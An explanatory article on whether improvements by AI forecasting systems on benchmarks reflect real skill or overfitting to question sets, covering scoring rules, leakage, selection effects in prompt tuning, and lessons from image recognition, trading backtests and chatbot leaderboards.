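# Do gains on AI forecasting benchmarks reflect skill or overfitting to the questions?

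## How forecasts are scored and how a question set can be overfitted

Judgemental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event, such as a coup or a court ruling, by weighing evidence about that event rather than extrapolating from a long series of past data. People do it on platforms such as Metaculus, where members publish probabilities on shared questions, and on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where they bet. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have built AI systems for the same task. Each system uses a large language model, a program trained to produce text. The scaffold is everything built around the model to make it forecast: the prompt, the search tools, repeated runs, the rule for combining the runs and any correction to the final number.

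Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a scoring rule. They also use question sets to tune a system, which means changing the prompt or another part of the scaffold, scoring the new version, and keeping the change if the score improves. A tuned system almost always looks better on the questions that guided the changes, but it won't necessarily forecast better on new questions, because the developer may only have fitted it to that set, an error statisticians call overfitting.

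### One question, from search to probability

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) follows a forecasting system as it works through a question from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for bots: "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" WorldAtlas is a reference site with maps, and President Trump had ordered in January 2025 that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America.

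Murphy's scaffold runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step the model picks an action, such as a web search, and writes down a probability with the evidence for and against. In one run, the probability started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after the first search returned the observation that renaming attempts usually fail. At the second step the model considered the signed order and the new label on Google Maps, and raised the probability to 0.65. It stayed there through seven steps of mostly fruitless searching. The model then submitted 0.28, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses static map images and that such sites take one to three years to update. The outcome was No. The scaffold ran the question five times. The other four runs missed the point about static maps, and the five forecasts averaged 0.57.

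Murphy ran this as a backtest in 2026, long after the answer became public. In a backtest, the developer withholds later information and has the system forecast as if from a past date. The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast, a second language model removes results that mention later events, and the scaffold blocks pages likely to contain the resolution. The forecasting model also needs a knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data hold little or nothing) earlier than the question. In a live test, the question is still open when the system forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls the live test the ideal, but it can take months or years, so most tuning relies on backtests.

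### Scoring rules

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. The WorldAtlas run that submitted 0.28 scores 0.28² = 0.078, and the five-run mean of 0.57 scores 0.325. The score for a question set is the mean over its questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Because squared probabilities are hard to read, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) introduced the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score). Higher is better, with perfect foresight scoring 100 and constant 50% forecasts scoring 50. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086 on the benchmark ForecastBench, which has a square root of about 0.29 and gives an index of 70.6. The index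 depends on confidence as well as direction, so this does not mean that they got 70.6% of the questions right. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would have the direction right each time but an index of only 51. Because of the square root, the same improvement in Brier score adds more to the index when the Brier score is already low. Going from 0.13 to 0.12 adds 1.4 points, while going from 0.04 to 0.03 adds 2.7.

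Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. Its baseline score is 100 × (log₂ q + 1), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one 100. On WorldAtlas, the 0.28 forecast gave No a probability of 0.72 and earns +53, while the mean of 0.57 earns −22. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a 99% forecast that turns out wrong scores −564; its Brier score is 0.98, only about four times that of a 50% forecast. The ranking of two systems can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

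The peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question: 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of the forecaster's q and the average logarithm of everyone else's. Imagine three bots on WorldAtlas that gave No 0.72, 0.50 and 0.43. Their peer scores are +44, −11 and −33, which sum to zero, as peer scores on one question always do. A positive peer score thus depends on the company as much as on the forecaster. (Metaculus also averages its scores over the time a question is open, which these examples ignore.)

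The Brier, baseline and peer scores are all proper, which means forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect 28 baseline points for forecasting 80% and 21 for forecasting 90%. The Brier Index is not proper on a single question, as Kučinskas and colleagues conceded in a correction, but the distortion becomes negligible over many independent questions.

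Many scaffolds end with a correction for systematic over- or underconfidence, usually Platt scaling. It multiplies the log-odds of the forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back into a probability. When b is zero, this is equivalent to raising the odds to the power a. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which a = 1.5 changes to 8 to 1, or 89%, and a = 0.5 changes to 2 to 1, or 67%. Developers choose the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on questions with known outcomes, so Platt scaling is itself a form of tuning. If those questions happened to contain few surprises, the fitted a will be too large and the forecasts on the next set will be too bold.

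### Four explanations of a gain

Suppose a developer reads the WorldAtlas trace and adds "institutions change slowly, so lean towards No" to the prompt. The mean Brier score then improves on the tournament's other questions. This improvement has four possible explanations.

(a) The improvement reflects skill that carries over. The model had been overreacting to dramatic news, the new line corrects this, and forecasts improve on all kinds of questions.

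(b) The skill may be limited to one model or one kind of question. Another model may never have had the weakness that the advice corrects, or the advice may help with questions about institutions but not with those about share prices. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, moved two models from its own scaffold into their vendors' agent software. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not change significantly. A test on GPT-5.5 alone would have wrongly suggested that the move helps models in general.

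(c) A system can exploit flaws in the question set or the test, of which there are two main sorts. The first is a predictable format. In the tournament that contained the WorldAtlas question, by Murphy's count, 25 of 113 questions resolved Yes. A program that ignores the text and always answers 22% scores 0.172 there, which is 0.078 better than constant 50% forecasts and far more than the usual gap between two good systems. On a set where 40% of questions resolve Yes, the same program scores 0.272, which is worse than always answering 50%. The second is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the system through training data or search. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American electoral politics, an association that dates from the 2021 riot. Leakage can also be purely logical. Given that the year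 is 2025, a system can work out that "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" resolved No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved Yes.

(d) Selection on noise. The new line does nothing, and the developer kept it because it got lucky on these questions.

Different tests distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what should happen to the gain in each case, ignoring noise in the test itself.

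| Explanation | Fresh questions from the same source | Questions from another source or period | Live questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Skill that carries over | stays | stays | stays |
| (b) Skill limited to one model or kind of question | stays | shrinks if the kind of question changes | stays if the live questions are of the old kind |
| (c) Use of a flaw | stays | vanishes unless the new source has the same flaw | vanishes if the flaw was leakage, may stay if it was a predictable format |
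| (d) Selection on noise | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes |

Testing on fresh questions from the same source can therefore only show whether a gain came from noise. The next step is to test on questions from a different source or period. If the gain shrinks there, it could reflect limited skill or an exploited flaw. A live test on questions of the original kind helps distinguish the two, because leakage is impossible and a gain from limited skill should persist. To check whether a gain is specific to one model, researchers need to apply the same change to another.

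The line between (b) and (c) is not sharp. If most of a tournament's questions resolve No year after year, a forecaster is right to lean towards No in that tournament. This lean becomes a flaw when people treat the score as evidence of ability elsewhere.

### How much noise there is

The interval around one system's mean Brier score mostly reflects which questions it happened to be given. Murphy split the variation in scores across 12 configurations and 400 questions and found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of it, and differences between configurations for under 3%. A paired comparison removes most of the variation due to questions. The developer runs both systems on the same questions and averages the differences between their scores on each one, so that the difficulty of a question cancels out.

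When FutureSearch compared two scaffolds on the same questions, the per-question scores correlated at 0.91. If the two sets of scores have the same spread, pairing them by question cuts the standard error of the difference to √(1 − 0.91) = 0.3 of what two separate samples of questions would give. Without pairing, the developer would need about eleven times as many questions for the same precision.

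Some noise remains, because two systems gain and lose on different questions. FutureSearch reports that its production system led the best single-model agent by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003, on 1,810 paired questions from its benchmark of past events. The score pools Brier scores with a comparable measure for numeric questions. If this is a 95% interval, its half-width is 1.96 × s/√1,810, where s is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single question, so s is about 0.065. Because 0.003 is rounded, s could be anywhere from 0.054 to 0.076.

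With s at 0.065, the interval is ±0.013 on 100 questions, which is wider than the lead that FutureSearch calls substantial. On 300 questions, roughly a season of a live tournament, it is ±0.007. A developer needs about 330 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.010 at the usual 5% level, and about 1,300 for a lead of 0.005. These figures apply to one pair of systems. The value of s will usually be smaller for two prompts that differ by a single sentence, because their forecasts differ less, and may be larger for two unlike models.

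### What choosing the best one adds

So far the developer has compared two systems chosen in advance. Tuning usually means trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score, which inflates that score even if all the versions are equally good. Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse.

*The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) gives the apparent gain from picking the top scorer among M equally good prompts, all scored on the same k examples, as approximately σ√(2 ln M/k), where σ is the standard deviation on one example. This is a large-M approximation, and it overestimates the gain for the values of M that matter here. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) instead uses the exact quantity, the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

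Take 100 prompts and 112 questions, the dimensions of a prompt search that Metaculus once ran with a different score. The standard error of one paired difference is 0.065/√112 = 0.0061. Multiply by 2.51 and the best of 100 equally good prompts appears to beat the old prompt by about 0.015, one and a half times the FutureSearch lead, out of nothing. Other sizes, worked the same way:

| Prompts tried | 112 questions | 400 questions | 1,810 questions |
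|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Adding more questions reduces overfitting a good deal. Trying fewer prompts reduces it surprisingly little, since going from 100 prompts to 16 removes less than a third of it.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are all equally good, that the errors are roughly normal and of the same size, that the differences are independent from prompt to prompt, and that the questions are independent of one another. The differences cannot be fully independent, because each one subtracts the same old prompt's score, and rewrites of one prompt tend to succeed and fail together. Hu and Tang handle this by splitting the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. Only the second part can make one candidate stand out from the others. In their experiments, where Qwen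 models rewrote their own instructions for text classification and school mathematics, this part made up between 44% and 60% of the error variance. If forecasting prompts behave the same way, the 0.015 should be multiplied by the square root of that share, which gives between 0.010 and 0.012. The figure would be smaller still for near-copies of one prompt.

Dependence between questions, by contrast, increases the selection effect. Dozens of questions may depend on one election, and a system that guessed the winner gets credit for all of them. Li and Long replace the number of examples with an effective number that counts independent blocks. In the worst case, where 112 questions fall into 28 groups of four and a system gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the effective number is 28 and the selection effect doubles to about 0.03. Paleka and colleagues point out that, among many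 forecasters, one that bets everything on a single outcome of the election is more likely to finish first than one that honestly spreads its probabilities, so the top-ranked system is probably overrated.

Measurements on other language tasks support the theory. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines whether an optimizer for prompts that detect toxic text had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. When the same test data picked and scored the best of the 5 to 17 candidates in each run, that candidate appeared 0.021 better in accuracy than the returned prompt. When one half of the data picked the candidate and the other half scored it, the difference was −0.001. In a pre-registered study by Hu and Tang, loops repeatedly rewrote an instruction and reused the same items to select among versions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on other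 items when the loops reused 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when they reused 256.

Choosing the best-scoring version can still be useful. If some prompts really are better, the winner will tend to be one of them, and part of its measured lead will be real. But the score used to choose the winner is not enough to determine how large that part is.

### Held-out questions and their limits

The standard remedy is to keep some questions out of tuning and use them only to check the result. For prompts, the reason differs slightly from the textbook one for trained models. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when prompts are only being compared, the researcher rather than the model learns from the development questions, by picking the best-performing prompt. The held-out questions give an estimate that this choice has not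 influenced.

A random split gives both parts the same mix of topics and difficulty, so the selection effect shows up as a drop between the two scores. But related questions can land on both sides. A system tuned on "Who will win the election?" already has a hint about "Who will win the primaries?" The same problem arises when one question appears several times with different resolution dates and the developer splits by record. Murphy fitted the Platt scaling on such a split for some comparisons, and warns that the scores may be too favourable.

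A time-based split puts every tuning question before every check question. This blocks hints from later events and makes the test harder, because the gain must also hold when the news changes. In a strict split, all tuning questions should have resolved before the forecast date of the first check question. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single election or pandemic affects all of them.

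Held-out questions become a less reliable test when they are reused. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that a held-out score is valid only if the developer arrived at the system independently of the held-out data. The first check meets this condition. If the result is disappointing and the developer changes the prompt and checks again, the second system depends on the held-out questions. After a hundred such rounds, the questions are just another tuning set, and the calculation above applies to them. This happens because the developer acts on the scores, even if nobody cheats.

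The risk of overfitting to a held-out set depends on how much each check against it reveals. Dwork and colleagues devised a procedure that compares the tuning score with the held-out score without showing the developer the latter. It only confirms the match when the two agree, and otherwise returns the held-out score with noise added. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) offers a related explanation of why reusing a held-out set is sometimes fairly harmless in practice. Developers who check only whether a new version scores well above the previous best learn little about the held-out set, so they have little room to overfit to it.

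The held-out set also has to be large enough to measure the gain precisely. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Errors that large can easily hide a real improvement or make a useless change look helpful.

Holding out part of a question set cannot expose a flaw that both parts share, even if the set is large and recent. If the search tool leaks later news, it does so on the held-out questions too. If an automatic generator writes questions whose wording hints at the answer, the hints appear in both parts. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based set. A gain that comes from such a flaw also appears on the held-out questions, so it can be mistaken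 for skill.

Leakage is especially hard to detect from scores. The usual check compares a model's results on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied this check to questions that had all resolved after the cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of five leading models still did better on the older questions, by enough to fail the check. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's forecasts and outcomes alone can never distinguish this knowledge from leakage. Doing so requires an outside reference, such as a second model whose training data certainly end earlier.

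Small leaks matter, too. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² of what it would have been without the leak, so moving half the way removes three quarters of the error. Tuning can unintentionally make this worse. When a developer tries many versions of a scaffold, one that happens to retrieve more leaked pages scores better, and the developer keeps it.

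The outcome of a live question cannot leak, because it does not exist yet. But a system may still look up the current market price and repeat it, which Paleka and colleagues note is enough to match the human crowd on some benchmarks. Live seasons are also short, and a developer cannot replay last season's news with a different prompt. To test whether tuning helped on live questions, the developer therefore has to enter the old and new scaffolds on the same questions at the same time. With 300 questions, a true gain much below 0.01 will usually go undetected.

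## Repeated testing in image recognition, trading and chatbot rankings

Researchers in other fields were reusing test sets long before anyone tuned a forecasting system, and in several of those fields they later checked the results on fresh data. They found that a decade of reuse had caused little overfitting in image recognition, but that past results in trading predicted almost nothing about later ones.

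### Image recognition and Kaggle

Researchers compare image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. For almost a decade, they chose model designs and settings by accuracy on the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the progress was real by repeating the original procedures to build new test sets.

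For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew on the same larger image collection as its makers, matched the keywords within each class, and had two graduate students label the results. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years and showed them in grids of 48 to paid workers, with at least ten judging each image. They then picked images so that the share of workers who accepted them was similar to that for the original set. This produced 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

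Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Either overfitting or harder images could explain this, and looking at one model's drop cannot separate the two causes, so Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer ones were developed after more rounds of tuning on the old test images, so if tuning had caused the drop, their advantage over the older models should have shrunk on the new images.

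The best model's lead over an older network grew on new CIFAR-10 images. On the original images, the older network scored 93.0% and the best model scored 98.4%, a lead of 5.4 points. On the new images, they scored 84.9% and 95.5%, a lead of 10.6 points. Across all models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking barely changed.

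Harder images, however, could account for the drop. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet set from the images that workers had accepted most often, average accuracy was 2 points above the original level instead of 12 below it. They could not rule out that reusing the original test set had inflated every model's accuracy on it by the same number of points. That would make the reported accuracies too high but would not affect the choice between models.

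Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner test. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, so the two should be equally hard. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap was within about 2 percentage points, and the gaps were roughly symmetric around zero. The best submissions showed somewhat more overfitting, but usually by less than a point.

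The five exceptions matter most for forecasting. One competition had a non-random split, another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. In Roelofs and colleagues' list, three of the six competitions with public sets of 400 examples or fewer are exceptions, compared with two of the 26 with larger sets.

Roelofs and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to reuse, because the gaps shrank among the best submissions. Noise is a plausible cause. For a model with 85% accuracy, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 209 examples has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse, so their reassuring result does not extend to sets of a few hundred. One competition might be a counterexample, since it received 35,247 submissions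 and showed no visible gap, but the paper lists its public set as 249,344 examples in one place and 696 in another, so it is unclear whether the set was small.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plotted competitions with large gaps between public and private scores and warned of overfitting to the public scores. But it chose some of these competitions because their gaps were large, so the plots cannot show how common such overfitting is.

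### Trading strategies

Traders also use the word backtest, to mean a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past prices. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies that users had developed on the trading platform Quantopian. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, reports that individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results. The correlation for annual returns was negative. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests someone had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

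The weak correlation alone does not prove overfitting, because the later period was so short. A common measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns. Over nine months, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.2. Suppose the true ratios of the strategies varied with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even backtests without any tuning would then explain less than 10% of the variation in the later ratios. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence, since noise in the later period affects heavily and lightly tested strategies alike. (People may also run more backtests on a bad idea, which would produce the same link.)

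Professionals' trading strategies also did worse in live trading than in backtests. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had promoted. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, explain that finance is so vulnerable to overfitting because real patterns are weak, competition weakens them further, and trials take almost no effort. A simple moving-average strategy has at least five settings, which gives billions of combinations across thousands of securities. They describe an online demonstration that generates random returns and then searches for the best days of the month to hold the asset. After a few hundred attempts, it finds rules that are very profitable on those returns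 but worthless on new data.

They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the version that scores best on one part of the data ranks below the median of all versions on the rest. Their procedure could be applied to forecasting prompts as follows, again with 100 prompts and 112 questions.

1. Score every prompt on every question, and sort the questions by date.
2. Cut the questions into 16 consecutive blocks of seven.
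3. Choose eight blocks for selection and keep the other eight for checking.
4. Find the prompt that scores best on the selection half, and look up its rank among all 100 prompts on the checking half.
5. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16. The share of splits in which the selected prompt ranks below the median is the estimate.

If all the prompts are equally good, the estimate should be around 50% on average, and choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random. An estimate near zero means that choosing the top scorer is useful, but even the best of the 100 prompts can have a score that overstates its skill. The procedure also cannot detect leakage that affects every block. It requires the results of every version tried, and Bailey and colleagues complain that published backtests almost never disclose even how many versions were tried.

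They prefer this procedure to a single held-out period partly because experienced researchers know how markets moved in that period and may design a strategy around it without noticing. Someone who writes a prompt in 2026 and tests it on questions from 2025 has the same problem, because they know what happened in 2025 even if the model has no information about that year.

### Chatbot and coding leaderboards

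Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical model turns these votes into ratings, and a language model rated 17 points above another beats it about 52% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants privately and could publish only the best. They counted 27 variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.)

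How much this practice raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but in one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation depended on an arbitrary spread between variants. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation combined the gain from picking a better model, which is what a ranking is for, with the gain from picking a lucky one. The operators estimated that luck alone would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

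That estimate is plausible. A rating from 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above average by luck. The gain is larger with less data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates it at 32 to 56 points for the best of 27 variants in a sample of 4,676 matches, depending on how the ratings are produced.

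Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. The operators pointed out that the confidence intervals, each about ±20 points, overlap. A difference this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so chance alone can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

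Arena can correct for luck by collecting new votes after a model's release. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several private variants, but Arena marks the published score of such a model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes do not remove gains from adapting a model to Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically judged test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operators object that this result is weak evidence about human votes.

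Unlike chatbot rankings, fixed benchmarks don't receive new votes that could correct a lucky score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 fixed benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the systems again. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than this. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the estimate reached 3.86 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

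These estimates cover only the published systems. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many unpublished variants there could be before a lead was no longer statistically significant. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in their scenarios a lead needed the same margin with 27 related variants as with 5 to 19 independent ones. Of the 394 leads they examined between adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 failed an ordinary significance test even before adjusting for hidden variants.

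### Limiting what developers learn from a test

The reusable holdout and the Ladder, both from 2015, make it safer to reuse held-out data by giving developers less information about it. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues guarantees, with high probability, that its results stay close to the true values even if the developer designs each new system in response to earlier results. It limits how much any one held-out example can affect what the developer sees. This limit is proportional to B/(σn), where B is the number of times the procedure may report a mismatch between tuning and held-out scores, σ is the amount of noise it adds, and n is the number of held-out examples. With 100 examples instead of 10,000, the same protection requires 100 times as much noise or a hundredth as many reported mismatches. After B reported mismatches, the procedure returns no more results.

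*The Ladder* is a rule for leaderboards. A participant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin; otherwise the old score stays. This keeps the displayed best score close to the true one over many submissions, but participants never learn about small improvements. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below ε takes on the order of M/ε³ examples, where M is the number of accounts a participant uses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a participant with one account would need a million examples to keep the error below 0.01. With 300 forecasting questions, the error is only guaranteed to stay below about 0.15. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that lets participants overfit severely when the sample is small.

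These are worst-case guarantees. The same formula would limit the error to about 0.03 on ImageNet's 50,000 original test images, and reusing those images did far less visible damage than that. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers had unintentionally been following something like the Ladder, or that their models were too similar for luck to separate them.

### Which precedent fits forecasting

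Image recognition had far more data than forecasting does, relative to the size of its improvements. On 50,000 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.18 points, while accuracy rose 26 points from the early network AlexNet to the best model that Recht and colleagues tested. Most changes that raised the score by a point were therefore real improvements. In forecasting, the lead of 0.010 that FutureSearch called substantial is only about 1.6 standard errors on 112 paired questions.

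Part of the problem is that the outcomes of events depend on chance, whereas the correct label for a photograph does not. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one system forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. The first system's Brier score is better by 0.010 on average, but it scores worse whenever the event does not happen, which is 30% of the time. A developer would need about 660 independent questions like this for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

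Different forecasting questions also depend on the same events, much as many trades depend on one market movement, or as all the brain recordings in the Kaggle competition came from seven people. A forecasting backtest resembles a trading backtest much more than it resembles ImageNet, because both backtests have little data, related outcomes and a developer who knows the history.

But the analogy with trading has limits. A profitable trading pattern tends to disappear when others exploit it, whereas the advice that institutions change slowly stays true however many forecasters follow it, although it would then give each of them less of an advantage in a prediction market or on a peer score. Prompts also steer a model whose knowledge comes mostly from training, and different versions of one prompt often produce similar forecasts, so choosing the best prompt leaves less room for luck than choosing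 the best of billions of trading rules. Large differences between models should therefore usually persist on new questions, as they did in image recognition. A small lead for the best of 100 prompts deserves the same suspicion that traders have learned to apply to backtests.

The image results largely rule out selection on noise (explanation d) as the source of a decade of progress. The trading results fit (d), but strategies that had worked before could also have done worse because the market changed after 2015, which would be closer to limited skill (b). On Arena, luck can add perhaps 10 to 20 points. The gain in the ArenaHard experiment was confined to one kind of prompt, which makes it an example of (b).

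## Prompt studies that found little effect

Among many equally good prompts, one will score highest by chance, so a top score is not evidence that prompts affect forecasting. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the prompts it tested made little difference.

### Thirty-eight prompts on 100 questions

In the first of two studies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 yes-or-no questions under 38 prompts. The questions came from ForecastBench's set of 8 December 2024 and included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024 and whether Clermont-Ferrand airport would be warmer a week later. All 100 resolved months after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for news.

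The control prompt asks only for a probability in a fixed format. Each of the other 37 adds or changes one idea. Some ideas, such as working step by step, come from research on language models. Others, such as starting from the base rate (how often similar events have happened), come from research on human forecasters. Still others, such as a warning against overconfidence, come from the psychology of judgement. A few prompts offer incentives, including a $100 tip for a perfect forecast that drops by $2 per percentage point, reaching zero at 50%. Read literally, this tip rewards extreme forecasts rather than accurate ones.

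Schoenegger and colleagues made paired comparisons by subtracting the control prompt's Brier score from each other prompt's score on the same question and model. Their preregistered main analysis was a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates each prompt's effect while letting the average difference vary by question and by language model. Among 37 prompts with no effect, about two would appear significant at the 5% level by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

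After the correction, no prompt was significantly better and two were significantly worse. The table lists the four prompts with the best scores, the tipping prompt and the two that were significantly worse. Negative changes are improvements. The control's average forecast was 45.3%.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Average forecast | Average change from control | Mixed-model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
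| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | 42.7% | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Base Rate First | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | 42.8% | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| Chain of Thought | Reason step by step | 43.5% | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| Step-Back | State a general principle first | 45.5% | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| Tipping | Earn up to $100 | 45.8% | +0.002 | +0.006 |
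| Bayesian Reasoning | Start from a prior and update it with each fact | 47.6% | +0.025 | +0.030 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Write five candidate answers and pick one | 47.0% | +0.028 | +0.033 |

A simpler analysis, also preregistered, tested each prompt's average change from the control. Frequency-Based Reasoning, Base Rate First and Step-Back remained significantly better than the control after correction, and the paper's conclusion that references to base rates help slightly is based on this result. But the test treats four models' answers to the same question as independent observations, so it overstates the precision of its results.

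The last two columns differ by about 0.005 in every row, and the mixed-model estimates for all 37 prompts sum to almost zero. The regression therefore seems to compare each prompt with the average prompt rather than with the control. If so, the average prompt beat the control by about 0.005. Almost any addition may help a little, or the control may have scored worse by chance on these questions. Chance plausibly explains at least part of the difference, because a prompt that merely repeats the question and one that says "Take a deep breath" each beat the control by 0.009.

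The best prompt's lead is also about what luck would produce. Each mixed-model estimate has a standard error of about 0.0055, so if all 37 prompts were equally good, the best should still lead the average by about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.012. The best prompt, Frequency-Based Reasoning, led by 0.014. Luck cannot plausibly explain the results of the two harmful prompts, which trailed the average by 0.030 and 0.033.

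Some of the differences between prompts may simply reflect a lean towards No. Prompts that lowered the average forecast tended to score better. Across the 37 prompts, the correlation between the average forecast and the change in Brier score is about 0.67, and Frequency-Based Reasoning produced the lowest average forecast. This pattern would arise if most of the 100 questions resolved No. Subtracting a few points from every forecast would then have produced part of the same gain without any reasoning about base rates.

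The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for the control. Models without current news had little basis for the extra confidence. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, offers some support from other questions, reporting that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did significantly worse in both of its prompt-optimization experiments, though the sample was small.

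### A second study on the same questions

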